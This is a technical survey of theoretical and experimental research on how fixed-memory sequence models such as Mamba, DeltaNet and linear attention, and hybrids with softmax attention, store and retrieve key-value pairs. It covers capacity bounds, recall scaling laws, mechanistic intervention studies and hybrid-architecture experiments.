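Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on copying by counting. A model reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, then a marker, and must reproduce the string. Everything it writes after the marker depends only on the state of its memory, so each state leads to one output. A memory with |S| possible states can therefore copy at most |S| of the D^L possible strings, and the error rate is greater than

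1 − |S| / D^L

It follows that a model fails more than half the time if its memory has fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits.

The proof makes no assumption about how the model updates its memory or how many weights it has, so it covers every fixed-state design. But the limit is loose at practical sizes. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

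They also proved that a two-layer Transformer can copy very long strings. It finds the earlier occurrence of the last n tokens and outputs the token that came next. This fails only if the string contains the same run of n tokens twice. For a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/D^n, which is less than 0.8% for 300 random letters and runs of five. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. The stored keys and values still grow with the text, so the result is consistent with the counting limit.

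In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues used a known result about communication to study recall. Suppose Alice has a list of N bits and Bob has a position in the list. Alice may send Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at his position correctly at least two thirds of the time. The length of Alice's message must be proportional to N.

They could do this with a recurrent model that recalls well. Alice turns her list into pairs, with each position as a key and its bit as the value. She runs the model over the pairs and sends Bob its memory. Bob enters his position as the query and reads the answer. The memory is a valid message, so it must also have a number of bits proportional to N.

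*Zoology* contains this proof for RetNet. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) extended it to any recurrent model on MQAR, provided that its memory entries are bounded. A condition like this is necessary because a single number of unlimited precision could store any list.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, proved that a recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than the text cannot do retrieval tasks such as associative recall, however many intermediate steps it writes out. The network can base those steps only on what its memory still holds after the text ends.

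These theorems concern exact performance on random data and don't predict how close a trained model comes to the limit. Jelassi and colleagues' own experiments show that the limit may matter little. They trained a Transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the Transformer. But 300 random letters contain only about 1,410 bits, which would fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits each, so a lack of storage does not explain Mamba's slower learning.

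Among models trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy at copying whole strings dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings became longer, while the Transformers' accuracy declined gradually. The Transformers also failed when a string contained a long repeated run, as expected if they copy by looking up recent tokens.

### Theorems about attention and gated convolutions

Memory size alone doesn't explain why H3 and Hyena do worse than other models with fixed memories. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues therefore asked how many parameters and layers each architecture needs to solve MQAR. In the table, N is the sequence length and c is the vocabulary size.

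| Architecture | Parameters sufficient for MQAR | Layers sufficient for MQAR |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, even without softmax | proportional to c² | constant |
| Gated convolution, fixed filters | about N log c | grows with powers of log N |
| Gated convolution, filters that depend on the input | proportional to t × N × c | constant |

The last row applies only if the sequence has at most t different distances between a query and its matching key.

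The attention result is important because its parameter count doesn't depend on the length of the text. But the construction gives every token its own coordinate, so with a vocabulary of 8,192 each vector would need 3 × 8,192 = 24,576 entries. These keys never overlap, so the proof doesn't need softmax. At a width of 64, thousands of possible keys must overlap, and the proof doesn't explain how a trained Transformer of that width solves MQAR.

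The two results for gated convolutions are also constructions. They prove that solutions exist, so they can't prove that gated convolutions are bad at recall. In a 2024 paper, Arora and colleagues proved that BaseConv, their simplified gated convolution, needs at least log(2d) layers to solve MQAR if its filters are fixed and each token has the shortest possible binary code, of length d.

For a vocabulary of 8,192, d is 13, and the bound is five layers with logarithms to base 2. Gating multiplies two linear functions of the input, so each layer can at most double the degree of the polynomial the network computes. Checking whether two 13-bit codes agree takes a polynomial of degree 26, which requires at least five layers. Longer codes weaken the bound, so it does not apply directly to wide models. The requirement that two-layer models be at least as wide as the sequence is long still rests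 on experiments.

### State size and recall in the Based paper

The same 2024 paper measured how recall depends on state size. Arora and colleagues trained six kinds of model on MQAR sequences of 256 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs, then tested them on sequences of 1,024 tokens with 4 to 256 pairs. Within each architecture, a larger memory almost always gave better accuracy, and softmax attention recalled everything.

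Even at equal memory, Mamba made the best use of a small memory among the existing designs, while H3 and Hyena did much worse. Based, the paper's own design, did better than Mamba. It combines linear attention over the whole text with softmax attention over a short window of recent tokens. With a window of 64 tokens, it recovered 90.8% of full softmax attention's recall accuracy. Some of the failures may come from unfamiliar inputs, since the test sequences contained up to four times as many pairs as the training sequences.

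The paper's language models had about 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. On the FDA extraction benchmark, the Transformer scored 73.2%, Based 24.4% and Mamba 12.9%. Their perplexities on AR hits were much closer, at 1.74, 1.87 and 1.96 in the same order. By *Zoology*'s formula, AR hits account for only about a quarter of the total gap for both Based and Mamba, so the share was already well below 82% for the fixed-state designs of 2024.

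### The measured laws of 2026

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured more exactly how recall depends on state size. They trained linear attention and DeltaNet on MQAR with state sizes S of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, and increased the number of pairs in proportion. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models retrieved about S/32 pairs, or 32 pairs for a state of 1,024 numbers. With 32,768 tokens, linear attention retrieved about S/36 pairs. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as expected from interference.

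They then held the state size constant and varied everything else about linear attention. The models had between 0.27 and 4.4 million parameters, widths from 32 to 512, and 1 to 16 heads, with keys up to four times as long as values or values up to four times as long as keys. Most had a capacity close to S/32. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest memory and some lopsided layouts with few heads. Extra parameters therefore don't improve recall much unless the memory also grows.

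In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren and colleagues explain such a law through hashing, which replaces items with short codes that rarely clash. In their account, Mamba gives every token a code of D numbers and compresses the codes of keys to N numbers. Its memory is an N × D matrix, the sum over all key-value pairs of the key's code times the value's code. To answer a query, the model reads the matrix and finds the token whose code is closest to the result.

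Codes this short can't all be perpendicular, but random ones nearly are. Each of the other stored pairs adds a small error that is as likely to be positive as negative, so most of the errors cancel. The total error grows with the square root of the number of pairs, N_f, rather than with N_f itself. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of a correct answer is about

p ≈ Φ( √(ND / (a N_f + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

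The first term measures how far the correct answer stands out from the errors, and the second estimates the highest score among the V wrong candidates. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the difference into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for MQAR, where the tokens after the pairs add more errors.

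For a given memory, the formula predicts that the expected number of correct answers rises with the number of pairs and then falls as interference takes over. When N is much smaller than N_f and a is 1, the peak is at S/32.3 for a vocabulary of 8,192 and at S/36.5 for 32,768, almost exactly the values Lindqvist and Orvieto measured. The closeness is partly luck, because setting a to 5/4 would give about S/40 and S/46. However, the ratio between the two peaks is about 1.13 for any value of a, and the measured ratio is 36/32, or 1.125.

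Koren and colleagues also proved that any fixed-state model with a memory of S numbers of b bits each needs b × S to grow at least in proportion to N_f log V. At a fixed precision, Mamba's requirement grows at the same rate, so a better design could improve on it only by a constant factor. In their experiments, accuracy depended on N multiplied by the number of layers, which shows that the layers' capacities add up.

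The proofs cover a simplified Mamba without gates or nonlinear steps. The full model followed the same curve, but Koren and colleagues fitted its value of *a* to the data, and the result was about half the simplified model's value. They also kept only the best of several training runs for each setting.

### Why one pair costs 32 numbers

The scaling may be the best possible, but the constant factor is poor. In an MQAR test with 4,096 keys and 4,096 values, each key and each value takes 12 bits, so 32 pairs contain at most 768 bits. The memory that holds them has 1,024 numbers, which at 16 bits each is 16,384 bits, about 21 times as many.

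Most of the loss occurs because the model spreads each pair over the whole matrix and must find the answer with a single multiplication. In the formula by Koren and colleagues, the chance of success depends on how many numbers the memory has, not on how precise they are. At a vocabulary of 8,192, each pair needs about 18 numbers (2 ln V) for the model to be right half the time, and more to be right reliably. Extra bits would record the sum of the pairs more exactly, but they would not remove the interference between pairs, which is part of that sum.

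A program could store the same 32 pairs as a list in 768 bits and search the list at each query. Linear attention uses more memory so that it can answer each query in one step, with a computation that doesn't grow with the number of pairs.

*Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that saves computation but not memory, because each head stores a table of 131,072 numbers. The head turns a key into 12 bits, which select one of 4,096 cells, and writes the value there. In a test with one layer and 512 pairs, this design and softmax attention both answered perfectly, while linear attention with the same number of parameters scored 34.0%.

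Dennis and colleagues argue that linear attention can keep apart only about as many pairs as its keys have entries, or 264 across their 22 heads. This limit applies to pairs stored without interference, but a model can tolerate some interference when its values are long enough to tell apart. Lindqvist and Orvieto's largest layer retrieved more than 3,000 pairs using eight heads with keys of 128 entries, or 1,024 key entries in total.

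### A single layer with 4,096 pairs

That layer's state held 131,072 numbers, the same as one layer of their 340-million-parameter language models. The S/36 law predicts that it can retrieve about 3,600 pairs at Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this by training single-layer models on MQAR, gradually increasing the number of pairs to 4,096 in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 pairs (84.0%) and plain linear attention 3,018 (73.7%). With N = 128 and D = 1,024, the hashing formula gives 85% if a = 1 and 67% if a = 5/4.

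A copying test, adapted from the one by Jelassi and colleagues, gave similar results. The models retrieved about one token for every 30 numbers of memory at a vocabulary of 4,096. With the larger layer and 4,096 random tokens from the full vocabulary, the designs diverged:

| Design | Forget gate | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | none | 3,701 |
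| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 3,605 |
| GLA, simpler version | one per head | 3,428 |
| GLA | one per row | 2,738 |
| KDA | one per row | 1,988 |

The model received the correct previous token at each step, and Lindqvist and Orvieto froze its memory while it reproduced the string.

The designs with one gate per head learned to forget almost nothing. In KDA, 43.7% of the rows lost half their content in less than one token, which left about 72 of the 128 rows in each head for long-term storage. When Lindqvist and Orvieto switched off KDA's forgetting without retraining, accuracy fell from 48.5% to 0.4%, because the rest of the layer had adapted to the forgetting.

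KDA stored the least in this test, yet it had the smallest deficit on AR hits among the four fixed-state language models. If storage were the bottleneck in those models, KDA would probably have recalled worst. This counts against capacity as the explanation, although the comparison is imperfect because a language model may learn different gates from a copying model.

The sizes involved also suggest that limited capacity doesn't explain the gap. The language models read 4,096 tokens at a time, so each input had at most 4,096 pairs of adjacent tokens. One layer can hold most of those pairs, and the models had 20 layers. If capacity adds up across layers, as it did in the Mamba experiments, the whole model could hold about 73,000 pairs. Yet all four designs fell well behind softmax attention on exact matches 512 or more tokens back. The main alternative explanation is training.

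The capacity figures are upper limits because the single layers only had to recall pairs. A language model must also use its memory to track topic, grammar and much else, and it can't know in advance which pairs the text will need again. Much longer texts could fill even a larger model's memory. By the S/36 law, the fixed-state layers of Qwen3.5-4B, which store 12.6 million numbers, would hold at most about 350,000 pairs.

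### Tasks where a hybrid needs less memory

A model could combine a fixed-size memory with a growing one if the first is too small and the second uses too many resources. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* that this saves memory on some tasks where the model must extract a small piece of information from a long text, then use it to look something up.

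One example is selective copying, in which the text contains number tokens, such as #5, among ordinary ones. The most recent number token determines how many positions back the model must look for the token to output. If the numbers run from 1 to N and there are M different ordinary tokens, a model made only of SSM layers needs at least N log M bits of memory, because it must be ready to output any of the last N tokens.

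If a Transformer has limited attention windows, the windows of all its layers must add up to a length proportional to the whole text, because the last number token may lie anywhere in it. A two-layer hybrid solves the task with a much shorter window. Its Mamba layer stores the latest number, which takes very little memory, and its attention layer looks back over a window whose length is proportional to N.

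Cooper and colleagues proved a similar result for a version of associative recall in which binary digits scattered through the text spell out the key. The Mamba layer collects the digits, and two attention layers then find the key and output the token after its last occurrence.

Small trained models showed the same pattern. On selective copying, a hybrid with about 2,000 parameters had perfect accuracy, while the pure models reached about 90% with six times as many parameters. A hybrid with the attention layer first did no better than the pure models. This is what the construction would suggest, since attention needs the number before it can look back. On recall with binary digits, the hybrid passed 50% accuracy and no pure model passed 40%.

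The result for Transformers is narrower than the term "pure Transformer" suggests. It sets a minimum size for the attention window, which a standard Transformer already meets because its window covers the whole text. The theorem proves only that a pure Transformer can't solve the task with a shorter window.

The construction for recall also assumes that the ordinary tokens are random and all equally likely. With 1,000 such tokens, any given one has a 99% chance of appearing in the last 4,600 or so positions, and a window of that length is enough. But in real text, a rare name may appear once at the start of a long document and not again until the end, and a short window would miss the first mention.

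## Experiments inside the models: which component links key to value

To recall a pair, a model must link the value to its key and later find that link. A memory large enough for thousands of pairs doesn't help if no component links each key to its value before storing them. Test scores don't show which component makes the link or which one finds it, so researchers change the numbers inside a running model and measure the effect on its answer.

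### Corrupting a key and restoring one activation

An activation is the vector that a component computes at one token. An interchange intervention copies an activation from one run of a model into another run on a different input. Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied this method to two-layer models trained on their recall test, which has 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192. On the shorter string A 4 B 3 C 6 A, it works as follows:

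1. Run the model on the string and save its activations. The model gives 4 a high probability.
2. Replace the first A with another key, such as D, and run the model again. The string no longer links A to 4, so the probability of 4 collapses.
3. Run the corrupted string once more, but overwrite one activation with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.
4. Measure the probability of 4. If it recovers, the restored activation carried the missing information.

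Aryaman Arora and colleagues restored the input to the second layer at one of three tokens. The first layer has finished by then, so the token where restoration works shows how far the first layer got:

- **The value (4):** the first layer has attached A's identity to the 4, and the second layer uses it for the lookup. This is induction, the method of induction heads.
- **The query (the last A):** the first layer has already found the answer.
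- **The key (the first A):** the first layer has moved nothing useful, and the second layer does all the work.

The table gives the probability of the correct answer for models of width 256.

| Model | Original string | Corrupted key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
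| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

Attention and Based used induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena retrieved the answer within one layer. H3 and BaseConv learned too little for their mechanisms to be traced. One Mamba model, of width 32, retrieved the answer in its second layer instead of its first.

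Results from one-layer models confirm the division. At a width of 256, Mamba reached 96.3% accuracy with one layer and 91.3% with two, while one-layer attention and Based models failed.

### How one Mamba layer does both steps

Mamba's recurrent step reads one token at a time, so some other part of the layer might link A to 4. Aryaman Arora and colleagues suspected the short convolution, which in Mamba combines each token with the three before it, so they retrained the model with shorter filters. Performance was near zero with no filter or a one-token filter, and jumped with a two-token filter. The filter must cover at least two tokens for the vector at 4 to include the A before it. The Based model also did much worse when they replaced its short filter with a long one.

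They then restored only the convolution's output inside a layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to a useful degree, restoring it in the first layer at the next key, B in the example, brought back the answer. The filter at B covers A, 4 and B, so its output can hold the whole pair. The convolution therefore links the key to its value, and the recurrent step stores the result and retrieves it when A appears again. Aryaman Arora and colleagues count this as induction too, although it happens inside one layer and places the pair at an unexpected token.

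### When key and value are not adjacent

A short filter works on A 4 B 3 because each value directly follows its key. In ordinary sentences, the distance between the linked words can vary. For example, a model may have to complete "The chicken was eaten by" after reading "John had chicken and Mary had pork". If the text instead reads "John decided to have chicken", "John" and "chicken" are further apart.

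Aryaman Arora and colleagues built Associative Treecall, a recall test with this property. A random grammar generates each string by repeatedly expanding symbols into groups of up to five. The last symbol of a group is the parent of the others, so a parent can be several tokens away from its child. At the end, the model receives one symbol and must name its parent.

Most designs used the same method as before. Attention, Based and BaseConv relied on induction, and the others retrieved the answer in one layer. Mamba matched or beat every other design at every width.

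Surprisingly, Mamba could still learn the task without its convolution, though it did better with it. At a width of 256, the version without it gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based and 89.7% for BaseConv. Restoring the value token now brought the answer back, so this version had learned the two-layer method that attention uses.

The two tests differ in other ways besides the distance between key and value. The tree test has only 20 different symbols, so a model could reserve memory for each one, and its models trained for twice as many passes through the data. Either difference might have helped Mamba succeed without a convolution. Some parent-child pairs are also more common than others, which rewards memorisation. When the researchers kept 20% of the possible question-answer pairs out of training, attention at width 256 scored 95.6% on familiar pairs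 and 68.1% on new ones.

### Is the short convolution necessary?

Okpekpe and Orvieto reached a different result on ordinary recall. They removed parts of a one-layer Mamba, tuned the learning rate for each version, and tested each one on MQAR with 8,192 tokens. They also added a convolution to a one-layer Transformer.

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without convolution | 98% |
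| Mamba without gating | 98% |
| Mamba's recurrent step in a Transformer-style layer | 98% |
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with convolution on queries, keys and values | 99% |
| Attention with convolution on keys only | 99% |
| Attention with convolution on values only | 99% |
| Attention with convolution on queries only | 2% |

The Transformer results fit the idea that a convolution links neighbouring tokens. With a filter on the keys, the key stored at 4 can include the A before it, so a query from the last A matches that entry and returns 4. A filter on the values works if it also reaches the following token, because the entry stored at A then includes 4. A filter on the queries doesn't help, because the last A already identifies the pair and the stored entries still don't link A to 4.

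Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments show that Mamba can learn without the convolution, so it evidently has another way to link neighbouring tokens. The experiments don't identify the method, but Mamba may use its forgetting mechanism. When Mamba reads the 4 after A, it multiplies a memory that already holds a trace of A by factors it computes from the 4. The result depends on both tokens, so it can carry information about the pair.

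Tuning alone may not explain the disagreement, because Aryaman Arora and colleagues also tried learning rates across a thousandfold range. But they scored only one answer per sequence, so each model trained on just 1.6 million answers, while Okpekpe and Orvieto trained theirs on about 80 million in a setting with 16 pairs. Okpekpe and Orvieto also tested widths up to 2,048, while Arora and colleagues stopped at 256. A convolution may therefore make the link between key and value much easier to learn without being necessary for it.

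*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) tested this by changing one part at a time. Each model had one layer, a width of 32, about 29,000 parameters and a memory of 1,024 numbers. The convolution covered four tokens and added about 500 parameters but no memory. The table gives recall accuracy at 32 pairs, averaged over 10 to 20 training runs.

| Design | Part added | Without it | With it |
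|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Short convolution | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Mamba-2, simplified version | Short convolution | 15.1% | 59.2% |
| RWKV-7, no convolution | Key-specific erasing | 39.0% | 65.3% |
| RWKV-7 with convolution | Key-specific erasing | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| DeltaNet | Forget gate | 56.1% | 51.8% |

The convolution made the largest difference, and its effect was similar in Gated DeltaNet, which erases by key, and Mamba-2, which only fades old memory through what Boesch and Wee call a diagonal update. Erasing by key also helped RWKV-7, a recent version of the RWKV recurrent network, by 26 points without a convolution but only 3 points with one. The forget gate had no measurable effect on average.

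How much the convolution helps depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate three times as high, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without a convolution and 99.9% with one, so the gain fell from about 47 points to 13. The simplified Mamba-2 without its convolution reached at most 17.2% across the three learning rates tested.

That last result may not be reliable, because the simplified version trains less well than the official Mamba-2 code, which scored 86.7% on the same test with its convolution. Testing three learning rates could also miss the narrow range in which Mamba learns to recall. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested the original Mamba, so their result doesn't directly contradict this one.

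All three studies support that a short convolution can link adjacent tokens with little computation. But some fixed-state designs can recall well without one, including Okpekpe and Orvieto's Mamba, Boesch and Wee's tuned Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba on the tree test. The evidence therefore suggests that the convolution helps models learn but is not necessary. All of these models are very small, with one or two layers, and use artificial text. Even at this scale, the differences between designs can disappear, as when Boesch and Wee raised the width to 128 and every design solved every setting of their recall test.

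### Gather and aggregate heads in large models

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for recall mechanisms in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared a Transformer (Llama-3.1-8B), two SSMs (Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B) and a hybrid (Zamba2-7B).

They began with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model must answer with a letter, so it needs to know the answer and also to find the letter beside it in the prompt. They found that two kinds of head cooperate on the second part:

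- A gather head condenses each option, such as "B. Access Point", into the vector at the line break that ends it.
- An aggregate head, in a later layer, compares those line breaks from the end of the prompt and copies information from the best one.

To test this, they cut as many layers from the end of Llama as they could before its MMLU score collapsed. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only one gather head and one aggregate head. This reduced model scored 66.3% on MMLU, close to the full model. Without either head, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Its score on six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense stayed at 39% throughout, so the two heads were responsible for retrieval rather than knowledge.

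The drop is so steep partly because the researchers had already removed every other head in those two layers. The full Llama model has more heads that can compensate. Removing its ten most important retrieval heads lowered its MMLU score from 68.1% to 61.9%, and removing twenty lowered it to 38.1%. On a simple test with 20 key-value pairs, the full model scored 85.6%, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

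SSMs also developed gather and aggregate heads, but these were weaker and spread weight onto neighbouring tokens, whereas Llama's focused sharply on the right one. The reduced Llama needed one aggregate head to recover 98% of its MMLU score. Llamba needed two to recover 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four of its smaller memory channels to recover 86%.

A replacement experiment gives the strongest evidence that these heads contribute to the gap between architectures. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. This model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, near Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then put back one original Llama layer at a time. Most replacements barely changed the MMLU score or lowered it, but layer 17 raised it to 50%, closing half of the gap. Restoring only one aggregate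 head from that layer gave 44%, and restoring two gave 50%, the same as the whole layer.

The other half of the gap remained, so a few heads do not fully explain it. Training the layers separately may also have made the SSM worse than ordinary training would have. Still, the result shows that a large benchmark difference can come from one part of a model.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Aryaman Arora and colleagues, whose small Mamba models did both steps in one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, since shallow models trained on artificial strings may learn methods that large language models don't use. The tree test makes this plausible because an option such as "Access Point" can be longer than a four-token filter, so another component has to gather it.

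### When the gates open too late

Large SSMs can also fail because they write the wrong things to memory. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two pretrained Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, a name followed by a phone book, then asked for that person's number. Since the name came first, the models only needed to store one number, so capacity should not have been a problem. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew.

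Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues then ran each prompt with and without the word and swapped only the gate values at the phone number's ten digits. In Mamba, these gates control how strongly a token enters the memory and how much old content it displaces. With the gates from the marked prompt, the model did almost as well on the unmarked prompt as on the marked one. The reverse swap removed the benefit. Multiplying the gates at those ten tokens could push accuracy close to 100% or to zero.

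Each layer computes its gates from the current token's vector alone, so that vector must contain the information that this entry matches the requested name before the gates can use it. In the unmarked prompt, this information took nearly ten layers to become clearly readable in the vectors, and several more to appear in the gates. Better gates improved accuracy at some earlier layers, so although the models could store the number, they often identified it too late.

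### What recurrent layers contribute in a hybrid

Hybrid models rely on softmax attention for the lookup. In Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues disabled the aggregation step of nine attention heads, and MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9% while the knowledge score stayed near 70%. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two versions of RecurrentGemma, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. The recurrent layers did not compensate, even with better prompts. Retrieval stayed almost perfect when they kept only 15% of the attention heads. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

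*Who Asks, Who Answers* shows that recall in the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B does not depend exclusively on its softmax layers. When the model was asked for one value from a dictionary of eight pairs, removing its first three Gated DeltaNet layers cut accuracy from 100% to 1%, although every softmax layer was still in place.

Another group of three Gated DeltaNet layers, just before the softmax layer that does the lookup, determines which pair the model retrieves. The researchers recorded this group's output at the end of a prompt that asked about one key, then inserted it into a prompt that had the same dictionary but asked about another key. In 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. Inserting only the group's recurrent memory had the same effect.

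The softmax layer finds the pair using a query supplied by the recurrent layers. It chose the right entry only about half the time when its query was computed without the recurrent layers, but every time when its keys were computed without them.

Removing the group did not change the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy, because later softmax layers compensated. The smallest model in the family, with 0.8 billion parameters, had less capacity to compensate, and its accuracy fell to 13% or lower. The researchers also replaced the corresponding layers of Granite 4.0, a hybrid based on Mamba-2, with those from Qwen3.5, using linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Granite reached 92% to 94% accuracy, compared with 1% or less when its own layers were removed and not replaced. The two different recurrent designs had therefore learned interchangeable ways to build a query.

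### Comparing whole architectures

Because designs differ in several parts at once, a gap between two of them may come from a part that one lacks. In Boesch and Wee's results, Gated DeltaNet without a convolution scored 51.8% and the official Mamba-2 scored 86.7% at equal memory. Mamba-2 includes a convolution, so the gap may not come from its memory update. When Gated DeltaNet also had a convolution, it scored 96.7% against Mamba-2's 86.7% at the same learning rate, and 100% against 95.5% after tuning.

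The same problem affects one-layer comparisons with attention. Adding a convolution to the Transformer removed Mamba's lead, so that lead is not evidence that Mamba's memory retrieves better.

A missing convolution doesn't explain every failure. The Hyena models of Aryaman Arora and colleagues had a convolution with a three-token filter and still recalled poorly, more likely because their long filters are fixed. To show that a particular memory update causes poor recall, an experiment has to change only the update, keep the convolution, depth and memory size the same, and tune each model separately.

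## Changes to the architecture: adding attention to models that lack it

Researchers can test whether poor recall causes the gap between architectures by giving a weak model a better way to look things up and changing little else. If recall is the main cause, the model should nearly match a Transformer and improve mostly on tokens that need a lookup. Otherwise, most of the gap should remain. The usual test adds a few softmax attention layers to a model made of convolutions or SSM layers. But attention can do more than recall, so a better overall perplexity doesn't prove that recall was the problem.

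### Two attention layers in H3

Before anyone had measured AR hits, Fu and colleagues tried adding attention to H3. They trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters, each on 50 billion tokens with the same settings. The hybrid versions used softmax attention in the second and eighth layers. The table gives perplexity on OpenWebText.

| Model | No attention layers | Two attention layers | Attention in all layers |
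|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 | – |
| Transformer | – | – | 20.6 |

H3 alone trailed the Transformer by 0.4 points, while the hybrid with attention led it by 1.0. Adding attention also moved Gated State Spaces, an older SSM that had failed the synthetic recall tests, from 3.4 points behind the Transformer to 0.8 ahead.

Without attention, H3 was 3.0 points better than Gated State Spaces, but the gap shrank to 0.2 points when each model had two attention layers. This fits the recall explanation, because Fu and colleagues had designed H3 to store tokens and compare them across the sequence, which attention also does. But both hybrids also beat a Transformer with attention in every layer, and they are unlikely to have recalled better than it did. Some of the gain probably had another source, which Fu and colleagues did not look for by splitting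 the loss by type of token.

They then trained larger hybrids on 400 billion tokens of the Pile. Compared with GPT-Neo, an open Transformer trained on the same corpus, the hybrids' perplexity was 8.8 to 9.4 lower at 125 million parameters and 5.4 to 5.7 lower at 2.7 billion. This comparison is less controlled, because a different group had trained GPT-Neo. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, the largest hybrid averaged 56.8% with no examples in the prompt and 55.5% with three, while GPT-Neo averaged 54.6% and 51.9%. Examples in the prompt helped neither model, so the hybrid's lead on this benchmark is not evidence of better few-shot learning.

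### Attention only where a lookup is likely

In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues tried to separate recall from the other benefits of attention by controlling where attention could act. They started from BaseConv, their simplified gated convolution. Input-dependent filters had already helped BaseConv on MQAR, but they are hard to build without using later tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore gave the model three softmax attention layers, which made up 10% of the layers at about 160 million parameters and 6.3% at about 360 million.

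Each of these attention layers had a switch for every position. The layer computed its usual weighted average of stored values and multiplied it by f_i, which was 1 or 0:

y_i = f_i × Σ_j w_ij v_j

A position with f_i = 0 received nothing from attention, although other positions could still retrieve its key and value. Arora and colleagues compared four ways to set the switch:

- **Full attention:** on at every position.
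- **Random selection:** on at positions chosen at random.
- **Repeated tokens:** on wherever the same token had already occurred in the text. A program compared the tokens directly, so the model did not have to learn this rule.
- **Learned selection:** a small linear layer scored every position, and attention was on at the highest-scoring ones, 256 per sequence.

In the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 A, the repeated-token rule turns on attention only at the last A, where the model needs to look up the 4.

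The table gives perplexities at about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | AR hits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| + random selection | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| + repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| + learned selection | 9.59 | 2.61 | 10.58 |
| + full attention | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Attention at repeated tokens closed 94% of the overall perplexity gap between BaseConv and the Transformer, and learned selection closed 90%. On AR hits, the two rules closed about 85% and 75% of the loss gap, respectively.

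The paper's headline figure, 97.4%, comes from the smaller models. At that size, BaseConv had an overall perplexity of 12.90, the Transformer had 11.01, and both rules brought BaseConv to 11.06:

(12.90 − 11.06) / (12.90 − 11.01) = 1.84 / 1.89 = 97.4%

The comparison of the smaller models favours the hybrids, because they had 162 to 166 million parameters and the Transformer had 125 million. The larger models were almost equal in size, so 90% to 94% is a better estimate.

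The random control tests whether any three attention layers would have had the same effect. At 360 million parameters, random selection made BaseConv worse overall and did not improve AR hits, so the extra layers did not help by themselves. The result was less clear at 160 million parameters, where random selection lowered perplexity on AR hits from 8.68 to 5.33 and closed about 41% of the overall gap, though the other rules achieved much more.

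The control shows that the choice of positions matters, but it is weaker evidence that recall is the reason. Later layers can't rely on an input that appears at random positions, so random selection may hurt performance for reasons unrelated to recall. A stricter control would turn attention on at an equal number of predictable positions where no token repeats.

### Gains on tokens that need no recall

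At 360 million parameters, attention at repeated tokens also lowered BaseConv's perplexity on tokens other than AR hits, from 11.52 to 10.50, slightly better than the Transformer's 10.62. Because these tokens are much more common than AR hits, they accounted for somewhat more than half of the total reduction in loss. At 160 million parameters, they accounted for about half.

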